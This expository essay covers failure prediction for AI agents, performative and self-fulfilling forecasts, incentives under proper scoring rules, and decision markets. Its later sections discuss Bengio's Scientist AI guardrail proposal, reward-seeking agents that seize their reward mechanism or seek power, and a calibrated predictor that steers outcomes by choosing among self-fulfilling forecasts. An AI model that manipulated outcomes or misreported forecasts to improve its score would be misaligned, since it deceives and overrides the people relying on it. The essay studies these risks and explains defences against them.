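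An AUC of 0.94 may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a predictor can score well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because it gives every attempt the same score.

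In a study of 80,036 coding runs, scoring each run by how often the same model failed the same task gave an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks. Monitors that examined the early steps of a run mostly reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In the study's main simulation, stopping unpromising runs to save computing for other tasks increased the number of tasks solved only when the AUC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The study did not test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but the critic's AUC also came from runs on many different tasks.

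### Trying every action from the same point

Even with a perfect risk score, the operator couldn't tell task A from task B. To measure how much this matters, researchers need to know what each action would lead to from the same point, but ordinary records contain only the result of the action someone took. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing results by replaying agents in ALFWorld.

The researchers first let an agent attempt a task. They then restarted the simulation, repeated the recorded steps up to a chosen point, and checked that everything matched the original run. From there they tried three actions: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program built into the simulator, and quitting. The values were the same as in the example of tasks A and B, except that 0.01 was subtracted for each step. They used the results to train a controller that chooses an action from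 the history alone, without trying the alternatives first.

The risk score had a calibration error of only 0.06, but acting on predicted failure had an average regret of 0.51 on points not used in training, measured against the best of the three results at each point.

To find out why, the researchers trained models on different targets but gave each one the same 26 facts about the run, the same learning algorithm and the same method for choosing thresholds. Only the approach in the last row of the table needed a different decision rule, because it uses two predictions.

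| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Benefit of handing over rather than continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Value of continuing and value of handing over | 0.069 |

Switching the target from failure to the value of handing over cut regret by more than 80%. In a second test, with points spread throughout each run, the same change cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098. Predicting the benefit of handing over worked less well than predicting its value, probably because you can't tell from the benefit alone when to quit. For example, if continuing is worth −1.0 and handing over −0.9, the benefit is positive but quitting is better than both.

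The risk score failed in the way the two-task example suggests. Among points with a predicted risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and no threshold separated the two. The researchers also recalibrated the agent's own stated confidence with Platt scaling, which passes every score through the same smooth curve. Calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose new thresholds. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, can lose information by giving different scores the same value, and it raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

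A real operator wouldn't have the simulator's expert program, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an online trial on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff. After every step, the policy could continue, hand off or quit, and its choice determined what happened next.

| Policy | Success | Tasks handed over | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | −0.39 |
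| Act on predicted failure | 37% | 48% | −0.15 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |
| Controller trained on the results of each action | 45% | 35% | 0.02 |

The trained controller succeeded more often than the policy based on predicted failure and handed over fewer tasks. Its value per task was 0.166 higher than that policy's, with a 95% interval from 0.153 to 0.176. But it was only 0.03 higher than the value of quitting every task after one step, and no interval is reported for that difference.

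Quitting looks good here partly because the scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. Without that penalty, but with the deductions for steps and handoffs kept, the same runs would give the trained controller a value of 0.29 per task, compared with 0.21 for either acting on predicted failure or always handing over. The controller's lead over the risk-based policy therefore doesn't depend on the penalty. The trial doesn't show how much of the lead came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions to quit. It doesn't isolate the effect of the training target either, because the two policies also used different inputs and decision rules.

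### When a risk score is nearly enough

A risk score is enough to decide when to step in if help works equally well in every case. Covering the orchard saved the trees on every frosty night, so the grower needed to know only the chance of frost. More generally, if help has the same expected value everywhere, its benefit depends only on the value of continuing without it. When that value falls steadily as the risk rises, the best policy is to step in whenever the risk is above some threshold.

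Zhang and colleagues found that their trained controller's advantage over acting on predicted failure varied widely between benchmarks. The controller cut regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. On two reasoning benchmarks, the reductions were 0.029 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.019 for HotpotQA, where the interval included zero. Help on these two benchmarks meant asking the same model to answer again with a tool.

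A small improvement could mean that the risk score already identifies the right action, or that the help is too weak for the choice to matter much. To find out which, the researchers recalculated the results as if help always produced the correct answer. The improvement on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that weak help had been the main limit. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the risk score already contained most of the useful information.

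If help always works, the true risk of failure is enough to decide when to step in. On these benchmarks, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and help subtracts 0.1. Stepping in is therefore worth 0.9, while continuing with failure risk p is worth 1 − 1.5p, so stepping in is better whenever p exceeds 1/15. In this calculation, any remaining advantage for the trained controller must come from better risk estimates or a better decision rule.

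Predicting only the value of handing over can also be worse than predicting failure. When the ALFWorld expert took only two steps and then stopped, a model trained on the value of handing over had a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for a model trained on failure. A model trained on the values of both continuing and handing over had a regret of 0.106. These figures come from just six runs, but they suggest that the success of a single target on ALFWorld depended on a capable expert.

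Zhang and colleagues supervised agents that used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for stronger ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that more capable models' failures within a task tended to be harder to predict. The AUC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat the benefit of stepping in as the quantity that matters for decisions, but note that there are not yet standard ways to estimate it or standard benchmarks for testing the estimates.

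Replaying each point took about twice as long as letting the agent continue once. In a separate test with four possible actions, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the improvement while running only the quarter of the additional trials where the predictions were most uncertain. The method requires restoring the earlier situation exactly, which a simulator can do. A school can't put the same student through a year twice, so it has to compare students who got help with students who didn't. Confounding can distort that comparison unless the help was assigned at random.

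## What do the scores mean once a forecast changes the outcome?

Suppose depositors pay close attention to an analyst's published probability that their bank will fail. If it is below 50%, they stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing.

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected log loss (nats) |
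|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.199 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.531 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.531 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.199 |

Over many such banks, an analyst who always publishes 5% and one who always publishes 95% are both calibrated and have the same log loss, but 5 in every 100 banks fail with the first forecast and 95 in every 100 with the second. A forecast of 40% is much too high and has a far worse log loss than either, yet the same number of banks fail as with the 5% forecast. Publishing a forecast affects how many banks fail, and neither calibration nor log loss measures that effect.

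### Being right about the world a forecast creates

Perdomo, who later led the Wisconsin study, and colleagues gave this problem its current form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a model, ℓ its loss on a case z, and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

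A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that resulted from using this one. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability concerns data the model's users can observe, while optimality also depends on the data that other models would have produced.

In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 95% are both stable and optimal. The definitions of "stable" and "optimal" don't take depositors' losses into account, so a forecast can match the probability it brings about, and have the lowest possible log loss, even if another forecast would have led to a better outcome.

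Retraining doesn't solve this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a model influences its surroundings and developers then retrain it on the resulting data. If the analyst's first forecast is 40%, about 5% of banks fail, so the next forecast is 5% and stays there. If the first forecast is 60%, about 95% of banks fail, and the forecast settles at 95%. The first forecast therefore determines whether most banks survive, and the later forecasts match the failure rate in both cases.

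In other cases, no forecast remains correct after publication. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam, so the chance falls to 10%. When the forecast is lower, they use the road and the chance is 90%. Retraining would make the forecast alternate between 90% and 10%, and it would be wrong every day. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and later looks mistaken because the measures worked.

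Economists and philosophers have long debated whether such events are predictable. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the doubts to Morgenstern in 1928. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 with proofs that some public forecast comes true if the outcome's probability varies continuously with the forecast. The traffic example has no such forecast because drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at a forecast of one half.

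Even if only one forecast matches the probability it produces, that forecast may not have the best score. Suppose depositors react gradually, so that publishing a forecast p gives the bank a failure probability of 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting probability, and its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast. Publishing 100% gives the bank a 90% chance of failure and an expected score of 0.10, and publishing 0% does equally well. Retraining would still move the forecast gradually towards 50%, for example from 90% to 82% and then 76%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest performative risk.

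According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms whose models perform well on the data they bring about. In one advance, Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find forecasts that shape events but that computationally limited tests can't distinguish from the true outcomes. Perdomo then asks whether such forecasts are valuable. The bank example suggests that they may not be, since both analysts would pass those tests.

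### When a harmful model gets better scores

In medicine, a prediction can influence the outcome by changing who receives treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Van Amsterdam, Van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

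The original example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones. The model learned from treated patients, so it predicts 40% and 60%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
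| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC, Brier score and log loss all improve. The scores improve because, without treatment, the outcomes of patients with fast-growing tumours are more predictable and differ more from those of the other patients.

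Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it gives some group of patients worse outcomes than the previous policy did, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The radiotherapy model is both. To find out when this happens, they studied a simple setting with two types of patient, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and now treat only one type. In this setting, the effect on patients depends on which patients the new policy treats, what the old policy was, and whether the AUC rose or fell.

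| New policy treats | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. The model's scores then separate patients with good and bad outcomes less well, so its AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would end a policy that saves lives. If doctors instead start treating low-risk patients and the treatment works, the gap in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients widens and the AUC rises.

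The researchers also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment worked about equally well for both types of patient, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The concern applies in practice to small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

The table is hard to use because hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and an AUC can also change when the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather give randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring such models focuses mainly on predictive performance.

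### Calibrated before and after deployment

Calibration did reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group of patients and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment policy stays the same or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

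The proof assumes that the model's forecast equals the historical risk for every type of patient. Calibration guarantees this when there are two types with different forecasts, but not when several types share a forecast. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% risk of death for 100 untreated patients, and 30 of them would die. Half of the 100 have a mutation that the model ignores. The hospital starts treating all 100, which cuts the risk to 10% for patients without the mutation and raises it to 50% for those with it. There are still 30 deaths, so the model is calibrated before and after, but the treatment has saved 10 patients and killed 10 others. Treating only the patients without the mutation would have reduced the deaths to 20.

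A weaker result holds without the assumption. If the mix of patients stays the same and the forecasts are calibrated both before and after, the average outcome at each forecast value has not changed, so neither has the total number of deaths.

Even when the theorem shows that the model didn't change average outcomes, the model may still have been useful. Suppose the medical centre had done the opposite and stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours. The same number would have survived and every forecast would have remained correct, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them, which was the centre's original aim. In the formula from the rain-dance paper, this benefit is the direct effect of an action on the payoff, which can be large even when the action has no effect on the outcome.

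### What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would announce

The forecasters discussed so far had no motive to influence anyone. But scoring rules can also be used to reward people or train AI systems, and a forecaster who wants a good score may want to influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast can't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

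Suppose a panic makes the bank fail 99% of the time instead of 95%. The expected log loss is then 0.056 for publishing 99% and still 0.199 for publishing 5%. A forecaster who cared only about log loss would publish 99% and cause the panic. The forecast would be honest in the sense that the forecaster expects it to be accurate once people have read it.

Forecasters can also have a reason to be dishonest, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show. Let f(p) be the event's probability after someone publishes p. The expected Brier score is

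(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecast, where p = f(p), makes the first term zero. Moving slightly away from that forecast hardly changes the first term, but it changes the second at a rate of f′(p)(1 − 2p). A small shift away from the honest forecast in the right direction therefore improves the score, unless the honest forecast is 50% or the forecast has no influence on the outcome at that point.

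For example, suppose a forecast of 30% would be accurate, and each point by which the forecaster lowers it reduces the event's probability by 0.2 points. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing about 23%, even though the true probability would then be about 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to lie in some situations, even when exactly one forecast would be accurate and influence is weak. For smooth scoring rules and randomly varying forms of influence, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

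Under the Brier score, the best-scoring yes-or-no forecast differs from the event's true probability by at most half the slope of f, the function that gives that probability for each possible forecast. A slope of 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. In simulations of 948 randomly chosen ways that forecasts could affect an event with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

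For yes-or-no events, other proper scoring rules can make misreports as small as the designer likes, but they have to penalize the same error much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. One such rule has penalties that grow exponentially with the forecast. If the slope of f can be as high as 1 and the designer wants misreports below one point, the penalty for a small misreport must be about 17 million times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half. If the slope is at most 0.1, a factor of about 5 is enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no proper rule can make misreports arbitrarily small for events with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids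 it in a model that includes audits.

When several forecasts would come true, the exponential rule gives the highest one the best score, and its mirror image gives the lowest one the best score. A designer who knew about the panic could therefore choose the version that leads to a 5% forecast, but would have to know which outcome is better.

Another approach is to choose each forecast as if the outcome's probability were already fixed. Retraining on past data does this, because the model can't change what has already happened. Retraining can lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the model for choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another, though in the bank example the starting point still determined which forecast the model reached. A prediction market with many small traders also produces nearly honest forecasts, because no trader can move the price much. Markets that price the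 outcomes of possible actions have further problems, because their prices determine which action the decision maker takes.

### Building AI that predicts without acting

Forecasters' incentives matter for a prominent proposal in AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that training AI systems to maximise rewards is dangerous. A capable agent may seek self-preservation and power because they are useful for almost any goal. It might also seize control of the mechanism that provides its rewards, like a grown bear that takes fish from its trainer instead of doing tricks for them.

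One proposal is a system called Scientist AI, which would develop causal theories from data and use them to estimate probabilities, without having goals. Researchers could use it to generate and assess hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that a separate program could block actions that are too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch.

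Bengio's team acknowledge the objection that people will act on the forecasts, so the predictor will influence the world anyway. They note that a predictor aiming to maximise its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, and that a predictor might also be free to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), includes an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster could use this choice to steer events towards a goal. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster who wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from 0, the number would reach 10 in about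 20 steps on average and then stay nearby. Every forecast would match the true probability, and the log loss would be 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who always said 50%.

The 2025 paper proposes several safeguards. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the real world. The predictor would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a long-term plan. Users would avoid questions with contradictory premises, because all answers to those are equally valid, so the predictor could choose freely among them. They could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the opportunity for self-fulfilling forecasts.

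Heitzig objects that this last question assumes the user doesn't see the answer, but the user does see it. Suppose the bank would fail with probability 60% if nobody published a forecast. The predictor correctly answers 60%, the analyst publishes it, and depositors panic, which raises the probability to 95%. The answer caused the panic even though the predictor had no incentive to cause one. Bengio's team suggests having a second copy of the predictor check whether releasing the answer would be harmful. That might prevent the panic, but it wouldn't give depositors a forecast that stays correct after they read it.

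The 2026 paper instead requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that happens because of a published forecast may affect how developers train the predictor or which version they keep. Developers may still add those events to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. This removes the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, because the predictor can't lower its training loss by causing a panic.

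Even with the incentive removed, training might still produce a predictor with goals. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar losses, and the second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that both numbers are small because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. But they haven't measured either number for a real system, so the guarantee is only as strong as those arguments. It also doesn't cover misuse, unintentional mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor.

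### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts?

Even a predictor without goals needs some way to answer a question when several answers would come true. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an intervention. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(event | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability. In the original bank example, this condition holds for 5% and 95% but not for 40% or 60%. A separate program then chooses between the consistent forecasts using criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. It would publish 5%. If no forecast is consistent, as in the traffic example, the program can choose one that comes as close as possible.

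This is a better basis for choosing than log loss, which can't distinguish 5% from 95%. But the system as a whole is choosing a forecast for its effects, even though the predictor isn't. Few people would object if that saved a bank, but if a forecast could swing an election to either candidate, the people who wrote the criteria might be deciding who wins.

Heitzig suggests avoiding the choice by using a fixed rule to report a range of probabilities. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. With no forecast, the chance would be 40%. Announcing 40% would discourage people and reduce it to about 31%, announcing 31% would reduce it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%. One version of the rule reports the whole range from 10% to 40%. The resulting probability stays within that range whichever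 part of it the founder acts on, as long as a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual numbers would provoke.

The system has no discretion under this rule, but its designers choose the rule. They could instead choose one that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which would give a range from 10% to 90%. That range would treat the possible futures more evenly but give the founder very little information. The narrower range leaves out the futures in which the startup will probably succeed, even though a forecast of 90% would have made success that likely.

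All these methods depend on knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. To choose 5% for the bank, the program needs the predictor's estimate of what would happen after a forecast of 95%. If the program always publishes 5%, we can use the records to check whether the predictor was right that depositors would stay calm after that forecast, but not whether it was right that they would panic after a forecast of 95%.

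## Can forecasts about actions not taken be scored?

A record of what happened after one forecast can't show what would have happened after a different one. Similarly, someone who asks an adviser to forecast the result of each possible action learns only the result of the action they take. Suppose a company will build either a solar plant or a wind farm and wants the one more likely to make a profit. Its adviser believes solar has a 50% chance and wind a 25% chance. The company builds whichever project gets the higher forecast, waits for the result and pays the adviser according to the log loss of that project's forecast. It can't score the forecast for the other project, because nobody finds out how that project would have done.

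| Adviser's forecasts | Company builds | Chance of profit | Adviser's expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 50%, wind 25% (honest) | Solar | 50% | 0.69 |
| Solar 20%, wind 25% | Wind | 25% | 0.56 |

The adviser gets a better score by understating solar's chances, but this halves the company's chance of a profit. The score improves because the wind farm's result is easier to predict and the false forecast about solar is never tested. Over many such decisions, the dishonest adviser's scored forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and have a better log loss than an honest adviser's. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who first noticed the problem.

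Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the adviser mistakenly gave solar a 20% chance, the company would build the wind farm and never discover the error. If the adviser mistakenly gave it an 80% chance, the company would build the solar plant, and the results of a run of similar decisions would reveal the overconfidence.

### Markets that cancel bets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The company would open a market for each project, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the project makes a profit. It would then build the project with the higher price, cancel all bets on the other, and refund the traders.

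Traders can have the same reason to lie as a single adviser. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the market forecast gives a solar project a 2/3 chance of making a profit and a wind project a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 1/3. Each trader earns the amount by which they improve the Brier score of the market's forecast for the chosen project.

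If the last trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also lowers the wind forecast to zero, the company builds the solar plant, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for the solar correction. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

### The coin experiment

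Prices can mislead even when no trader is trying to influence the decision. In 2025, Bolton Bailey tested this on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, using a thought experiment by the blogger Dynomight. Hanson quotes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, and a day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind coin B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the bets on the other coin.

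Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but B's price reached 90 cents. To see why, let x be the price of a contract on B, and let c be the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B is the tails coin. With probability 0.59, B is the heads coin, its price rises above A's and the contract pays $1. With probability 0.41, B is the tails coin, and the buyer gets x back with probability c and otherwise loses it. The buyer breaks even when

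x = 0.59 + 0.41cx, so x = 0.59/(1 − 0.41c).

If the organiser never cancelled the bets on a tails coin, the contract would be worth 59 cents. A 5% chance of cancellation is enough to make it worth more than a contract on A, and an 84% chance makes it worth 90 cents. If cancellation were certain, buyers could not lose, so they would pay up to $1.

With c at 84%, a price of 90 cents is perfectly calibrated, because B lands heads in 90% of the cases in which the organiser flips it. But someone choosing between the coins needs P(heads | do(flip B)), the chance of heads if they simply decide to flip B, which is 59%. The price is higher because the market tends to choose B when B is the heads coin, much as the village tended to dance when rain was already likely.

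The coins differ by only one percentage point, but the bias can hide a much larger difference. If B had a 30% chance of being the heads coin, its contract would still be worth 73 cents at the same cancellation rate, well above A's 60.

The bias did not lead to the wrong final choice in Bailey's experiment, because traders learned what B was before the markets closed. Dynomight's second version removes that safeguard. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close immediately, and on a 2, the organiser reveals what B is. The markets are equally likely to close before or after the revelation, so c is one half and B's contract is worth 74 cents. If the markets close first, the organiser flips B even though A is the better coin. The organiser would still flip B if it had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, because its contract would be worth 62 cents.

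### Can better timing remove the bias?

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give biased prices, but argues that a well-designed market can avoid the bias. The bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999.

The new information may be something that only the decision maker knows. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. Suppose traders know that the shares will be worth $100 if the executive stays, and either $80 or $110, with equal probability, if the executive goes. The board knows which, and will dump the executive only if the shares would rise to $110. The market conditional on dumping therefore prices the shares at $110, although they would be worth $95 on average if the executive were dumped regardless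 of what the board knew.

Hanson's remedies are to let people trade if they have the decision maker's information, and to announce the decision time shortly beforehand so that traders needn't worry about later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. In the second coin game, the options would then be A, B and waiting. A contract on B would be worth 59 cents, because no news could arrive between the price and the choice. Waiting would be worth about 72 cents, because there is an even chance of finding out what B is before choosing.

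This answers part of the objection. If the decision depends only on the final prices, and traders can see those prices as they make their last trades, they learn nothing new from the decision. The price of the chosen action can then be a fair estimate of what the action would cause. But few boards would act on prices alone, and letting insiders trade helps only if their trades make the price reflect all relevant information before the decision.

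Dynomight objects more broadly that cancelling bets distorts what people are willing to pay, so prices reflect correlation rather than causation. This can happen without a public announcement if some traders already know what coin B is. The others can expect those traders to push its price down if it is the tails coin, so they can buy at a high price with little risk. Prices would therefore still be too high in the days before the decision, even if the final price were fair.

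Better timing also doesn't stop traders from lying to influence the decision. In the solar and wind market, no news arrives between the last trade and the decision, and the company follows the prices exactly, yet the last trader still profits from misreporting. Announcing the time of the decision might even help a manipulator choose when to trade.

### Taking every action some of the time

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem with a single adviser is general. If the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast they like best, no score that treats all outcomes alike, such as log loss or the Brier score, can guarantee that the adviser will reveal the best action and forecast its result honestly.

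Chen and colleagues showed that the decision maker can restore the incentive for honesty by choosing at random, on two conditions. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker must divide the score by the probability of the action they took. If R(a) is the probability of taking action a and S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for it, that forecast contributes

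R(a) × S(a)/R(a) = S(a)

to the adviser's expected total. The probabilities cancel out, so the adviser can't gain by changing them. Statisticians use the same weighting to estimate the effects of policies from records.

Suppose the company builds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. The adviser from the first example then has the following expected log loss.

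| Adviser's forecasts | Ordinary log loss | Log loss divided by the action's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Solar 50%, wind 25% (honest) | 0.68 | 1.26 |
| Solar 20%, wind 25% | 0.60 | 1.48 |

The decision maker must weight the score as well as choose at random, because with the ordinary score the adviser still does better by lying. With the weighted score, the adviser does best by being honest. Chen and colleagues' proofs leave out log loss because it can be infinite, but the probabilities cancel in the same way for log loss. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

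In a decision market, the company can even set the probability of taking each action after seeing the final forecasts, as long as no probability is zero. To see why, suppose two traders disagree only about an action that the company will never take. Both expect the same score from any given set of forecasts, so the same forecasts are best for both, but those forecasts can't match both traders' beliefs. The guarantee of honesty covers only traders who think just about the trade they are making. A trader who plans to trade again might gain by misleading others first. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how to run a market of this kind by trading contracts instead of submitting forecasts.

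### When trying an action is dangerous

The company now has to build the worse project 10% of the time, which lowers its average chance of a profit from 50% to 47.5%. A smaller probability would reduce that chance by less, but the company would learn more slowly. If it took the less promising action once in every 1,000 decisions, it would need about 100,000 decisions to check 100 forecasts about such actions. It would also have to multiply the adviser's score by 1,000 each time it took that action, so the adviser's pay would depend heavily on a few rare events.

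Choosing at random may be tolerable for power plants but not for actions that could cause a disaster. If an action would do €1 billion of damage, a 0.1% chance of taking it costs an average of €1 million per decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives less extreme examples, noting that random choice is hard to accept for construction projects and loans.

Another problem is that a human decision maker often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action if the random draw selects it, as Hudson points out. If the adviser expects the company to back out, the adviser could keep a false forecast from being tested by making it alarming enough.

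The company could announce that it will never take certain actions, then choose at random among the rest. That would avoid the danger, but forecasts about the excluded actions would remain unchecked. A government that tests proposed changes could likewise reject a few approved changes at random, which is usually safer than adopting a few rejected ones. But those cases would show only what happens without a change, so forecasts of the rejected changes' effects would remain untested.

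### Paying the adviser in shares

A decision maker who won't choose at random can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends one action and predicts its result, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They prove that the decision maker can reward the adviser for recommending the best action and correctly stating its expected value, but not for accuracy about anything else, such as how widely the results might vary.

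Rewarding other kinds of accuracy would favour predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1 for the bad action and 0.1 for the best one.

The solution is to give or sell the adviser shares in the result. Suppose the energy company offers contracts that pay $1 each if the recommended project makes a profit, charging 1 cent for the first contract, 2 cents for the second and so on. An adviser who recommends solar should keep buying until the price reaches 50 cents, for an expected gain of $12.25, while one who recommends wind should stop at 25 cents, for an expected gain of $3. The adviser therefore does best by recommending solar, and the company can tell from the number of contracts they buy how likely they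 think a profit is.

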